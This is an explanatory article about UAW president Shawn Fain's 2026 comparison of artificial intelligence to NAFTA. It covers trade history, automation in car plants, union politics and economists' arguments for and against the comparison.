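# Shawn Fain's comparison of AI to NAFTA, April 2026

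## What Fain said on Capitol Hill, and the background

Shawn Fain is the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents workers at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler. At a press conference on Capitol Hill in Washington on 16 April 2026, he compared the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). American unions blame NAFTA, which took effect between the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994, for the loss of millions of manufacturing jobs. Fain argued that workers had suffered for believing promises of shared prosperity in the 1990s and were now hearing the same promises about AI.

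Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, brought the speakers together. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, he wanted to press Congress for a moratorium on AI data centers, the computing sites that train and run AI systems. The month before, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had introduced a bill to stop or slow construction of these centers.

The American Federation of Teachers published its own account of the event. Its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke, as did Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants and Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United. Liz Shuler spoke for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, to which the UAW belongs. The federation has 65 member unions with nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President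 Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Among these speakers, only Fain led a union rooted in manufacturing, the sector where Americans felt NAFTA most.

The speakers asked for somewhat different things. Sanders opened with the moratorium, which he wanted to keep in place until the country had a plan for workers and communities. Shuler urged workers to bargain for protection against AI and automation in their union contracts, and urged Congress to write comprehensive safeguards. Weingarten doubted that bargaining would be enough, and asked "Why should we be doing this contract by contract" when the problem was national. Nelson wanted regulation in place before anything else happened.

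Fain emphasized who would collect the gains. "A handful of billionaires want all the profits," he said, and the working class had to get its "fair share". He also mentioned his long-standing call for a 32-hour working week, which Axios noted some advocates of AI also consider realistic.

### The comparison with NAFTA

Grant Schwab of The Detroit News reported Fain's remarks at length in an article that also ran in the Miami Herald as *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. Fain spoke from a lectern with the slogan "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS" and began with the 1990s. He said working people had already seen millions of jobs destroyed "on false promises of shared prosperity". Those promises, he said, were that NAFTA would create millions of jobs and raise living standards everywhere, and that anyone who lost out would get retraining.

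"Instead of all that, we got millions of jobs and thousands of communities destroyed," Fain said. He added that the country got the Rust Belt, the declining industrial towns of the Midwest and Great Lakes, and with it "an angry working class that is ready to burn it all down".

Turning to AI, he said "the same greedy corporate power brokers" now wanted people to believe that "killing millions of jobs in the name of AI" would be good for them. If the purpose of AI was "to finish the job" and wipe out whatever work had survived NAFTA and other "bad trade deals", he said, then "it's a nonstarter".

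The condition and the slogan on the lectern both allow for AI on other terms. Fain was objecting to a particular use of the technology. A shorter working week at the same pay would be one way for workers to share in what AI produces.

Researchers can check several parts of the argument, including how many jobs NAFTA eliminated, whether the retraining reached the people who needed it, and whether AI is removing jobs. The claim that the "same" people are behind both NAFTA and AI is less precise. Sanders named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison at the press conference, and only Musk runs a car company. Fain's phrase fits better if it refers to employers in general, because the managers who decide whether to buy an AI system for a car plant hold the same positions as those who once decided whether to move its work to Mexico.

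Fain also drew on an older text, the UAW's constitution, which warns against the worker becoming "an adjunct to the tool, rather than its master". In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, a report for The Hill, Shapero quotes him as saying, "We will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI." This complaint is about dignity and control at work, and it would stand even if no one lost a job. NAFTA offers little guidance on it, because the agreement changed where people made things far more than how closely machines directed them.

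Shapero recalled that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had suggested that AI could replace all white-collar work within 18 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a milder prediction. These warnings do not fit Fain's comparison well, because by his account NAFTA's promoters promised more jobs, while some of the most prominent builders of AI are predicting fewer. They are also more about office work than factory work. Sanders spoke of both, listing transport and manufacturing alongside engineering, accounting and law.

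### The UAW and its president

The union's full name is the United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America. Its members build cars, aircraft and farm machinery. In the speech covered by CBS News' *UAW president Shawn Fain slams free trade policies, supports tariffs*, Fain also included workers in higher education among those the union stands for. CBT News' *UAW federal oversight costs exceed $25.3 million as investigations intensify* puts the membership at 392,447, based on the union's annual filing with the Labor Department. That was a 4.6% gain during 2025, according to ArcaMax, after little change in the years before.

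Fain was a young electrician in Kokomo, Indiana, in 1992, when the three governments were concluding NAFTA. The UAW's video announcement, *NAFTA Sucks* (2025), describes how trade policy decided his vote in the 1992 presidential election. He took office as UAW president on 26 March 2023, after a run-off in the union's first direct election of top officers. Later that year he led the strike against the Detroit Three (Ford, General Motors and Stellantis) that made him famous, according to Labor Notes' *UAW Members Voting for International Officers* (2026).

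Fain spoke on Capitol Hill a few months before the UAW's next officer election. Delegates nominated candidates in June, and members voted by mail from late August. Gruenberg (2026) reported in *UAW's Fain claims re-election with two-thirds of the vote* that Fain took 68% in the unofficial tally. According to the union's notice, *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election* (Mayhugh, 2026), the new officers serve four-year terms from 16 October. A court-appointed monitor oversees the union under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The cost of that oversight has risen above $25.3 million, and CBT News attributed part of the increase to investigations into Fain and his leadership team.

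### What NAFTA changed, and what replaced it

Free trade in cars between the United States and Canada is older than NAFTA. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institute, traces it to a 1965 pact that removed tariffs on cars and parts with at least 50% American or Canadian content. Mexico instead required carmakers selling there to use 60% Mexican content.

NAFTA extended duty-free trade to the whole continent, and Mexico agreed to wind down its industrial policies. To cross a border duty-free, a car had to satisfy "rules of origin", which required at least 62.5% of its value to come from the three member countries. A company could assemble cars in Mexico with Mexican labour, use parts from all three countries and sell the cars in the United States without paying a tariff. NAFTA also let investors from one member country take another member's government to international arbitration,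 for instance over expropriation without compensation. Unions objected to both the duty-free trade and the investor protections because they made offshoring (moving production to another country) cheaper or less risky.

The promises Fain described appear in President Bill Clinton's case for NAFTA. Clinton predicted more sales of American cars in Mexico and more American jobs, and said that side agreements on labour would bring "an even more rapid closing of the gap" between American and Mexican wages. According to Brookings, car production in the United States and Canada did not expand. The Mexican car workforce grew from 167,000 in 1994 to nearly 1.3 million by 2018, but Mexican wages did not converge with American and Canadian wages. Companies also defeated union drives by threatening to relocate, so NAFTA could weaken workers' bargaining position even in plants that never moved. It is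 much harder to say how much of the American job loss NAFTA caused, and Brookings attributes some of it to uncompetitive products and processes.

NAFTA has always had critics in both parties. Donald Trump campaigned against it in 2016, and his first administration negotiated its replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020. The new agreement raised the required regional share of a car's value to 75%. It also required that workers earning at least $16 an hour produce 40% to 45% of that value, and that 70% of a carmaker's steel and aluminium come from North America. It ended investor arbitration between the United States and Canada and narrowed it for Mexico. It also created a procedure for quickly investigating labour abuses at individual Mexican plants, whose goods can be held at the border. The Biden administration opened more than 50 such cases,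 18 of them in the car industry, and about 20,000 Mexican workers benefited.

The new rules had little effect on where cars were made. Many companies found it cheaper to ignore them and pay the ordinary American tariff on passenger cars, then 2.5%. Others met the wage requirement with the American and Canadian workers they already had. In 2024 a car worker in Mexico still earned $5.66 an hour on average, compared with $30.86 in the United States.

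The UAW thinks the USMCA has continued the harm done by NAFTA. In UAW (2026), a white paper the union announced in June, Fain wrote of "undoing the damage of NAFTA and its successor". The year before, he had called Trump's tariffs on imported cars "a major step in the right direction", as quoted in People's World's *UAW President Fain calls for a movement that puts the working class*.

The white paper came out shortly before 1 July 2026, when the three governments had to review the USMCA jointly and could have extended it for another 16 years. The United States declined, and Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'* that annual reviews would follow. (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the USMCA.) In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (WTAQ, 2026), Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, cited the agreement's shortcomings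 and American trade deficits with Canada and Mexico.

The USMCA remains in force until 2036 unless the governments agree otherwise or one of them withdraws. Meanwhile, the United States taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50% (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney met Trump on 18 November and described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). At the start of December, Greer thought an interim agreement was possible at that month's G20 summit in Miami, though technical work might remain afterwards (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*).

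### What "AI" covers in a car company

Industry insiders told FOX 2 Detroit for *AI in the auto industry* that auto companies had used AI for at least a decade in quality inspection, troubleshooting and maintenance, and more recently in self-driving cars. Inspection software typically compares camera images of a part with examples of good and faulty ones and flags likely defects. Maintenance software looks for patterns in a machine's sensor readings that tend to come before a breakdown. Either can take over part of someone's job and leave the rest.

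Cheryl Thompson, a consultant who spent 31 years at Ford and started there in the skilled trades, told the station that new and refitted plants would all be "AI assisted" and would need skilled tradespeople to make that work. Those trades include electricians, and Fain used to be one. Joe Tavares of Resolute Building Intelligence expected more quality checks and thought the final ones would be harder to automate than lifting and holding a piece of sheet metal. Both were giving opinions about the future, and neither said how many jobs they expected.

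Office and engineering software is a second branch. On 16 April, the day of the press conference, Microsoft (2026) and Stellantis announced a five-year agreement to develop more than 100 AI projects in areas such as customer care, product development and operations. The plans include software to help design and test vehicles, predictive maintenance, and a global cyberdefence centre. All Stellantis employees already had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat assistant, and the company was starting with 20,000 licences for selected roles to use the fuller version, which works inside office programs.

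The agreement gave Fain's warning a timely example from one of the UAW's largest employers, but it is weak evidence about assembly jobs. The two companies gave no employment figures and announced no robots, and most of the work they described is done by engineers, customer service staff and IT departments.

A conventional industrial robot on an assembly line repeats programmed movements, usually behind a safety fence, and needs little of what people now call AI. A collaborative robot, or cobot, works beside people without the fence and has to limit its force or stop when someone gets in the way. A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach, so in principle a company could put it at a workstation designed for a person without rebuilding the line. AI matters most for humanoid robots, because a machine that moves between tasks has to recognise objects and adjust its grip and balance.

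Whether Fain's largest fear comes true depends far more on improvements in these kinds of robots than in office assistants. Civic Media (2026) reported in May that he was warning of car plants running largely without human workers unless the government stepped in. The same column said that General Motors, to the union's relief, had just announced it would spend $830 million to expand its engine, transmission and parts plants, including factories in Romulus and Saginaw, Michigan.

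## Fain's case that AI repeats NAFTA

Fain made the comparison in a few sentences and left some of its steps unspoken. A sympathetic listener could fill them in like this:

1. Politicians and employers sold NAFTA to workers by promising new jobs, and retraining for anyone who lost out.
2. NAFTA destroyed jobs instead, along with the towns that depended on them.
3. The same interests are now making the same promises about AI.
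4. Workers again have no say in the terms.
5. Therefore AI should not go ahead until workers have protections.

Fain makes claims of fact about what NAFTA's supporters promised, what NAFTA did, and what AI companies promise today. Whether those companies belong to "the same interests", and whether workers should believe them, are questions of trust. His claim that workers have no say is about power. His conclusion is a judgment about fairness that depends on the unstated assumption that people who lost by accepting an assurance are entitled to a guarantee the next time.

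This version of the argument does not depend on a forecast of mass job losses. A worker who thinks they are unlikely can still want protection from them, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn. But the argument does require that NAFTA did real harm, because without a broken promise there is little reason for the distrust.

Fain told his audience that NAFTA's supporters had promised "millions" of jobs. The UAW's June white paper, *Trade and the American Dream* (2026), cites a smaller promise by Clinton, who said when he signed the agreement that it would create 200,000 American jobs by 1995.

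The closest parallel between AI and NAFTA is the promise to help workers who lose out. Haglund (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is the UAW's latest life-threatening crisis*, noted that OpenAI has proposed a tax on robots and a public fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens. These proposals resemble the retraining that workers were promised in the 1990s, because someone else would have to deliver them. Only Congress can levy a tax, for example, and the help would probably arrive after the jobs had gone.

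The UAW describes a lopsided contest over who had a say in NAFTA. More than 2,700 companies and trade associations joined the main business lobby for the agreement, and General Motors led the lobby's campaign in Michigan. The Mexican government spent an estimated $35 million on its own lobbyists. The union had warned in 1991 that the agreement would do nothing to protect workers.

Still, Congress voted on NAFTA, and opponents could try to defeat it there. A carmaker can buy robots without a vote, so in this respect workers have less say over AI than they had over NAFTA. UAW members can bargain over automation when they next negotiate with the Detroit Three in 2028, but most factory workers have no union to bargain for them. By the union's figures, the unionized share of manufacturing workers fell from 19.2% in 1993 to 7.4% in 2024.

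### Relocation, and the threat of it

Part of the UAW's account is that companies moved plants to Mexico for its low wages and not for its customers. The union takes Mexico's exports as proof. In 2025 the country exported 86% of the cars it made, and 78% of those exports went to the United States. The union's main example is Stellantis, where some workers at the Saltillo truck plant earned as little as $2.54 an hour in 2022. A new UAW member now starts at $27.92.

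In 2023 Stellantis moved production from Belvidere, Illinois, to Toluca, Mexico. The Belvidere plant had employed 5,000 people as recently as 2018. During the 2023 strike, the union won a commitment to reopen the plant, but by early 2026 it had not produced any new cars.

The union's white paper also argues that NAFTA hurt workers whose plants stayed open, because it "made the mere threat to close a factory that much more powerful". Union members asked for less, according to the paper, and workers without a union became afraid to form one. A count of closed factories would miss this harm, because these workers kept their jobs but at lower pay than they might have won.

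A union has less bargaining power when the company can move abroad. A company considering a move compares what it pays at home with what it would pay abroad, plus the cost of the move, shipping and any tariff. The total cost of producing abroad sets a rough ceiling on what a union can win, because above it the company saves money by leaving. NAFTA lowered that ceiling by removing tariffs and making investment in Mexico safer. For passenger cars, safer investment probably mattered more, because the ordinary American tariff was already low.

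Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, looked for these threats in union campaigns. The commission set up under NAFTA's labour side agreement paid for the research, which she published in *We'll Close! Plant Closings, Plant-Closing Threats, Union Organizing and NAFTA* (1997). *We'll Close* (1998), a version of the article in Facing South, reported that about 15% of employers shut all or part of the plant after workers voted for a union, three times the rate of the late 1980s. In a further 18% of campaigns, employers threatened to close during talks over the first contract.

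Bronfenbrenner later studied more than 400 union elections held in 1998 and 1999. AlterNet's *Offshore Threats Curb Labor Unions* (2000) reported that more than half of the employers threatened to close all or part of their operations. The share was 68% in industries that can move fairly easily, such as manufacturing, and 38% in those that cannot, such as hospitals and shops. Only 3% carried out the threat.

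The gap between 68% and 38% is the best evidence for the union's account, because it suggests that employers threaten more when they really could leave. But a hospital cannot move to Mexico, so some of the threats behind the 38% must be an ordinary tactic against unions that has little to do with trade. Bronfenbrenner's data also came from the unions' lead organizers, according to Multinational Monitor, and these organizers had an interest in describing employers as ruthless. A rise in closures since the 1980s does not show that NAFTA caused it, because companies could also move to China or the American South.

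The UAW also cites recent cases at Mack Trucks and John Deere. Mack workers struck for 39 days in autumn 2023 and won a better contract. During the talks, the company had looked at land for a new factory near its Pennsylvania plant, but less than six months after the strike it announced that it would build in Mexico. John Deere has cut more than 2,000 jobs in Illinois and Iowa since 10,000 of its workers went on strike in 2021, while putting tens of millions of dollars into its Mexican plants.

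The union believes Deere was retaliating for losing the strike. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits Deere recalculating its costs after wages rose, or responding to lower tractor sales. The result for the workers is much the same in each case. These cases also show the limits of the threat to leave, since workers at both companies went on strike even though they knew their employer could do so.

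The damage from threats should show in wages. The union calculates that American car workers' real pay fell by roughly 30% between 1993 and 2023, and that even after the 2023 strike it was 18% below its pre-NAFTA level. The white paper does not estimate how much of this came from the threat of moving. Non-union plants in the South and the concessions workers made around the 2009 bailouts also pushed pay down.

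### How a threat to automate could work

Automation gives companies another alternative to meeting workers' wage demands, besides moving jobs abroad. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) describes a growing economics literature in which automation, freer trade and immigration are substitutes for firms that want cheaper labour. If so, the cost of the cheapest option limits how high wages can rise.

Suppose a machine that can do an assembler's job costs a company the equivalent of $60 an hour over its working life. It doesn't threaten a union whose members cost $50 an hour. If the machine's cost drops to $45, the company can ask for concessions without buying any machines. The workers are then worse off, even though an economist counting the jobs lost to AI would find none.

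The threat to replace workers with machines only works if they believe it, and for a long time they had reason not to. General Motors installed the world's first industrial robot in 1961. In the 1980s its chief executive, Roger Smith, spent a reported $90 billion on automation, according to Haglund, and robots at the company's Hamtramck plant painted each other instead of the cars. Better AI makes the threat more plausible, even before the machines can do the work.

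Something like this may already be happening at Factory ZERO, GM's electric vehicle plant in Detroit. GM laid off 1,300 workers there in late March because its electric models were selling slowly, and it has also brought in about 50 collaborative robots, or cobots. James Cotton, who leads the union local at the plant, said in the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future* that GM should bring back some of the laid-off workers instead, and he worried that more cobots would follow. GM said the machines work alongside its employees and improve safety.

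The layoffs had another cause, and no one in the report described GM using the cobots to demand lower pay. But the plant shows how the fear can arise, because workers waiting to be called back can see machines arriving in the building where they used to work.

A threat to automate may also be easier to use than a threat to move. Closing a factory is expensive, public and hard to reverse, which limits how often a company can threaten it. But a company can automate one workstation at a time while the rest of the plant keeps running, so it can pressure a few workers at a time and do so continuously.

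Automation can also divide a union such as the UAW, which has an unusually wide mix of occupations. Electricians and other skilled tradespeople may gain work from the same robots that take it from assemblers, whereas all of them lose when a plant moves to Mexico. Parker compared two American cases from between 1950 and 1975 and argues that a union's mix of occupations determines whether it accepts or fights automation.

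### The idea in the union's own history

This suspicion of machines predates Fain's comments on AI. The phrase he used on Capitol Hill comes from the preamble to the UAW's *Constitution of the International Union* (2022). The preamble accuses management of already designing work to make the worker "an adjunct to the tool rather than its master". It says that this, together with the "authoritarian climate of the workplace", robs workers of their dignity.

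In that sentence, management is at fault rather than the tool, because management decides how people and machines work together. The preamble's remedy is a voice for workers, including the right to take part in decisions "before such decisions are made". This is the basis for Fain's complaint about power, which a retraining course would not answer because someone else would already have made the decision.

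The constitution also lists shorter hours among the union's first aims. In 2024, Fain testified for a 32-hour week before a Senate committee that Sanders chaired. In the text the UAW published, he said that one worker now does what twelve used to do, and that the union had campaigned for a 30-hour week in the 1930s and 1940s. The Senate passed a 30-hour bill in 1933, but it failed after employers fought it. Fain said that productivity had risen by 400% since the 40-hour week arrived in 1940 and "nothing's changed".

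That is too sweeping, because although hours barely moved, for decades after 1940 workers took their share as higher pay, health insurance and pensions. In its own white paper, the UAW describes the 1930s to the 1970s as the era of the American Dream and credits strong unions for that success. This account supports Fain's case better than his own version does, because it suggests that workers share in the gains from new machines when they have the power to insist on it, and that they have much less of that power now.

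The last new technology to worry the union was the electric car, which has fewer parts than a petrol car. Haglund recounts that the union once estimated the switch could eliminate over 30,000 jobs making engines and transmissions, but it still supported President Biden's push for electric cars. Then Trump ended the incentives for buyers, carmakers went back to petrol engines, and the danger receded before anyone could test the estimate.

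A sceptic would say that the union has raised this kind of alarm before and the jobs are still there. Fain could answer that the jobs survived because the government changed course, as he wants it to do with AI.

Fain's language had hardened by 16 June 2026, when he told about 900 delegates at the UAW convention in Detroit that AI and humanoid robots were a "profound threat" and that "we are in a fight for humanity". According to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*, he returned to NAFTA, which he said had destroyed millions of jobs, and warned that AI threatened to "finish the job".

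Fain also described companies using AI to make a shrinking number of workers "work harder, faster, and longer hours, typically for less money". He said that productivity had soared, partly because of AI in factories, and that wages had not kept up. If companies kept using AI as "an accessory to that crime", he said, it had to be stopped.

This is a stronger argument than the one about AI wiping out manufacturing work. It holds even if most plants keep most of their workers, and the union can test it by comparing output, hours and pay. It is also closer to the white paper's account of NAFTA, in which many of the workers who lost out kept their jobs.

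The UAW reported that convention delegates raised strike pay to $550 a week and committed $100 million to special organizing and bargaining efforts. The convention produced no detailed plan for AI, and neither Fain nor Shuler, who had spoken to the delegates the day before, set out specific bargaining demands on automation.

### Why NAFTA, and why this audience

Comparing AI to NAFTA has a political advantage over citing the car industry's many examples of machines replacing workers, because people who agree on almost nothing else agree that NAFTA was a mistake. Sanders, then the only independent in the House, voted against it in 1993, as did 59% of the Democrats in Congress and 24% of the Republicans, by the UAW's count. Trump later made opposition to it part of his first campaign. Fain is therefore speaking to both Sanders' supporters and the many car workers who voted for Trump.

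Fain had already tested that common ground with tariffs. He endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and called Trump "all talk" on labour issues, according to Michigan Public's *How this auto union leader's support for Trump's tariffs scrambled labor politics* (2025). In March 2025, Trump put a 25% tariff on imported cars, and the union called it a "victory for autoworkers". The White House circulated the praise the same day in *UAW Praises President Trump's Auto Tariffs* (2025).

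Two weeks later, Fain explained the limits of his support for tariffs. In *President Fain's remarks from April 10 Livestream*, he backed tariffs on cars, heavy trucks and farm machinery, where he said American plants had room to make more. He estimated that the Detroit Three could add 50,000 jobs by running their existing plants at full capacity. He opposed "reckless, chaotic" tariffs on every country and the use of tariffs as a weapon in disputes over immigration or fentanyl.

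Fain insisted that the union was negotiating with Trump, not aligning with him. In the same speech, he attacked the administration for stripping a million federal workers of their bargaining rights. The UAW had said in early March that workers had suffered all the pain of NAFTA and "won't suffer all the pain of undoing" it.

Fain's support for tariffs is in tension with his warning about AI. Tariffs make it more expensive to use Mexican workers, but they don't stop a company from using robots in Michigan. If trade and automation are substitutes, as in the research that Parker describes, a tariff that restricts trade gives companies more reason to automate. Fain could win back the production that NAFTA sent away but far fewer of the jobs. His case for tariffs therefore depends on his case for controls on automation, which he has worked out in much less detail.

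Trump has continued to treat Fain as an ally on trade, though this does not commit Trump to anything on AI. He singled out Fain and the Teamsters union for praise at a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, according to *In post-election press conference, Trump hails UAW, Teamsters support* (2026) from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to Fain.

Some Republicans have gone further. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said "we need to give workers rights over AI in the workplace", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). He also supports the Teamsters' call for a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. Axios reported in April that Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, has grown closer to Trump and wants the government to require a safety driver in robotaxis. So an alliance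 like the one against NAFTA has at least begun to form, although mostly around drivers rather than factories.

UAW members re-elected Fain by a large margin that autumn. He beat five opponents, and the runner-up, Rich Boyer, took 14%. Only a little over 10% of the union's 400,000 active members and 600,000 retirees returned a ballot, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026). For the dozen members the magazine interviewed, the biggest issue was the better contracts the union had won under Fain. They also wanted pensions and health care in retirement, and some raised automation and job security.

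The result, then, can hardly be called a vote for his views on AI. Activists in the union's reform wing were more willing to make that connection. Gary Chynoweth, vice chair of the reform group UAW Member Action, said members had chosen Fain because they wanted to use the 2028 talks to win health care for retirees and "protection from A.I. layoffs".

Fain's slate won every seat on the union's executive board except one regional director's. Mayhugh announced in *UAW President Shawn Fain, International Executive Board Sworn In* (2026) that the new board had taken office. It will still be serving during the 2028 negotiations with the Detroit Three, when Fain will have to turn the comparison with NAFTA into contract demands.

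## The case against the comparison

Carmakers will probably argue in those negotiations that they have to automate. Sam Fiorani, a vice president at the research firm AutoForecast Solutions, made that argument to the Miami Herald in June. He said cars sell in a global market, and competing in it means more automation and "in some cases, fewer humans on the assembly line". A company that holds back on automation, he said, is "giving up a competitive advantage to someone else".

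Carmakers worry most about competition from China. According to Brookings, by the Biden years Chinese producers such as BYD could make far more cars than Chinese drivers wanted, enough to meet over half of estimated world demand. If Fiorani is right, workers who keep robots out of a plant may lose their jobs anyway when the plant loses its customers. Carmakers also say robots make work safer by taking over lifting and awkward movements that injure people.

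Cheryl Thompson, the consultant who began in the skilled trades at Ford, thinks some workers could benefit from AI. She told FOX 2 Detroit that a skilled tradesperson could hope for better pay, a career ladder and "a seat at the table", because carmakers will need such workers. She called for a partnership in which companies show workers how AI makes their jobs easier.

Fain's side can reply that workers already heard the argument about competition in the 1990s. Clinton said in 1993 that NAFTA would help North America compete with the European and Asian trading blocs. The Detroit Three then lost market share at home, across the region and worldwide. Their decline shows that workers can make the sacrifice and still not get the security they expected in return. It doesn't prove that NAFTA made the companies less competitive, because they might have lost even more market share without cheap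 Mexican plants.

Fiorani's argument is also stronger for one company than for the whole industry. If Ford alone cuts the labour in each car by a fifth, it can undercut GM. If every carmaker does the same, none gains an advantage over the others, and the jobs are lost unless people buy more cars. A rule that slowed automation in every American plant would not put any domestic carmaker behind its domestic rivals.

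Such a rule would not bind factories in China. But a 100% tariff and restrictions on Chinese software already keep Chinese electric cars out of the American market, so American carmakers compete with them mostly abroad, in countries such as Mexico, where BYD is the fourth-largest seller. Fain can therefore accept slower automation more easily than the carmakers can, as long as the tariffs last and American buyers put up with higher prices.

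Fiorani accepts that jobs will go. He expects robots to replace people on assembly lines everywhere "eventually", though he thinks cobots, which are designed to work with people, could prolong assembly work. He and Fain disagree mainly about whether the consequences of stopping this shift would be acceptable.

The two sides are closer on safety. Andrew Bergman, a union organizer laid off from Factory ZERO, agrees that technology could make work safer. James Cotton, the president of his local, is more worried about the machines, because one of the cobots working beside his members recently malfunctioned.

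Thompson is probably right that electricians can gain, but there will not be enough new jobs for them to replace the assembly jobs lost. A company buys robots to save labour, and it would save little if it needed a new electrician for every assembler it replaced. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* (2026), a working paper from the Baker Institute at Rice University, cites findings from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that AI has so far helped high-skilled workers do their jobs rather than displacing them. The OECD also found that the occupations most at risk from automation employ a larger share of young and less-skilled workers.

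### A different kind of shock

Some economists object that when automation eliminates jobs, it does so differently from trade. They usually compare AI with the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Much of their reasoning also applies to NAFTA, because both moved manufacturing to lower-wage countries.

David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped coin the term "China shock", said on a podcast that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*). He explained why to Gardels in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. Chinese competition hit particular towns that made furniture, clothing or toys, and it wiped out whole industries at once. Autor expects AI to change tasks within industries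 and to spread its effects across the country. He said millions of clerical jobs have already gone with little outcry because "There is no clerical capital of America".

Autor's other reason is that American companies hated Chinese competition because it undercut their prices, but will welcome AI because it lets them produce the same things with less.

In its effect on employers, AI looks more like NAFTA than like the China shock, which supports Fain's comparison. NAFTA and AI both give employers a way to save money on workers, whereas the China shock threatened employers along with their workers. Carmakers welcomed NAFTA, and GM campaigned for it, because it offered them cheaper labour.

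The evidence on local damage is mixed. *Untangling Trade and Technology*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, studied 722 US local labour markets between 1980 and 2007. It compared areas whose industries faced Chinese imports with those that had many routine jobs, which computers could take over. Imports reduced total employment, and factories cut managers and professionals as well as production workers. Computers eliminated routine jobs, but growth in other work largely made up for them.

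If AI has effects like those of the office computer, Fain's comparison exaggerates the danger, but assembly-line robots may have different effects. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared industrial robots with Chinese imports in the same 722 areas from 1990 to 2015. To isolate the effect of robots, they combined each area's earlier mix of industries with the growth of robot use in other rich countries, which local conditions in America could not have caused.

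Both robots and Chinese imports sharply reduced factory employment. Robots also reduced employment in shops and business services, while Chinese imports, if anything, increased employment outside manufacturing. Only robots shrank the local population, mainly because fewer people moved in. Each new robot kept away about four people of working age.

In Faber and colleagues' economic model, differences in how much money each change saved could explain the gap. A large saving lets businesses cut prices and expand much more than a small one does, which creates more work elsewhere in the area.

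The car industry uses more industrial robots than any other, so this study bears more directly on Fain's members than the one about computers. It suggests that automation can hurt a car town at least as much as imports do. But it covers older robots that repeat fixed movements, so it gives little indication of how many jobs newer ones will take.

Other economists disagree with Fain about what caused past job losses. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) reports James Heckman and Hanming Fang's argument that automation, not trade, caused most of the loss of manufacturing jobs. They say trade with China mainly moved jobs from one region to another. Economists are divided on this, and Rogelberg attributes 59.3% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to China. If Heckman and Fang are right, Fain's history is weaker but his warning is stronger,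 because the automation he now fears would have caused most of the earlier losses.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, accepts the comparison with China but expects AI to create more jobs than it removes. AI "is following the same playbook", he wrote. He notes that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, and that their real output rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024. A car worker could read the same figure differently, since manufacturers employed fewer people over those years. For displaced workers to take the new jobs Slok expects, the jobs would also have to appear where the old ones were, or the workers would have to move.

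#### How concentrated, how fast and who decides

Trade did so much harm partly because the damage was concentrated in a few places. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, compares how concentrated exposure is in each case. The ten areas most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average area. For AI, the ten most exposed areas have only 1.2 times the average. When job losses are spread across many places, more of the people who lose jobs can find other work nearby.

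Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University disagrees and foresees a "wired belt" of damaged cities similar to the Rust Belt (reported in Angelo, 2026, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). He estimates that 14 metropolitan areas that depend on knowledge work, such as San Jose and Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss of places that depend on traditional manufacturing.

EIG and Chakravorti both write mainly about office work. EIG counts the tasks that AI software could do in half the time or less, which leaves out robots. Car assembly is much more like the industries that Chinese competition hurt, because a single plant can dominate a town.

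EIG also argues that AI threatens better-educated and better-paid workers, who recover more easily. Low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to China lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' pay over the following 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. UAW members earn more than many factory workers, but that may not protect them, because much of their pay comes from a union contract they cannot take to another employer.

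The speed of job losses also matters. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor told Mounk that about four million American manufacturing jobs disappeared in seven years during the China shock, though imports did not cause all of the loss. He thinks a labour market can absorb a change spread over ten years that would overwhelm it if it happened overnight.

American employers have so far adopted robots slowly, adding only about 1.5 per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2015. EIG concedes that office AI could move much faster, because replacing someone who works on a laptop might take little more than installing a program. But a carmaker has to buy robots, fit them into the line and get them working, which gives the union more time to respond than a sudden closure would.

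NAFTA and AI differ less in who decides than they appear to. Congress approved NAFTA, which made the rules more favourable to moving factories, but companies decided whether to move them, just as companies will decide whether to buy robots.

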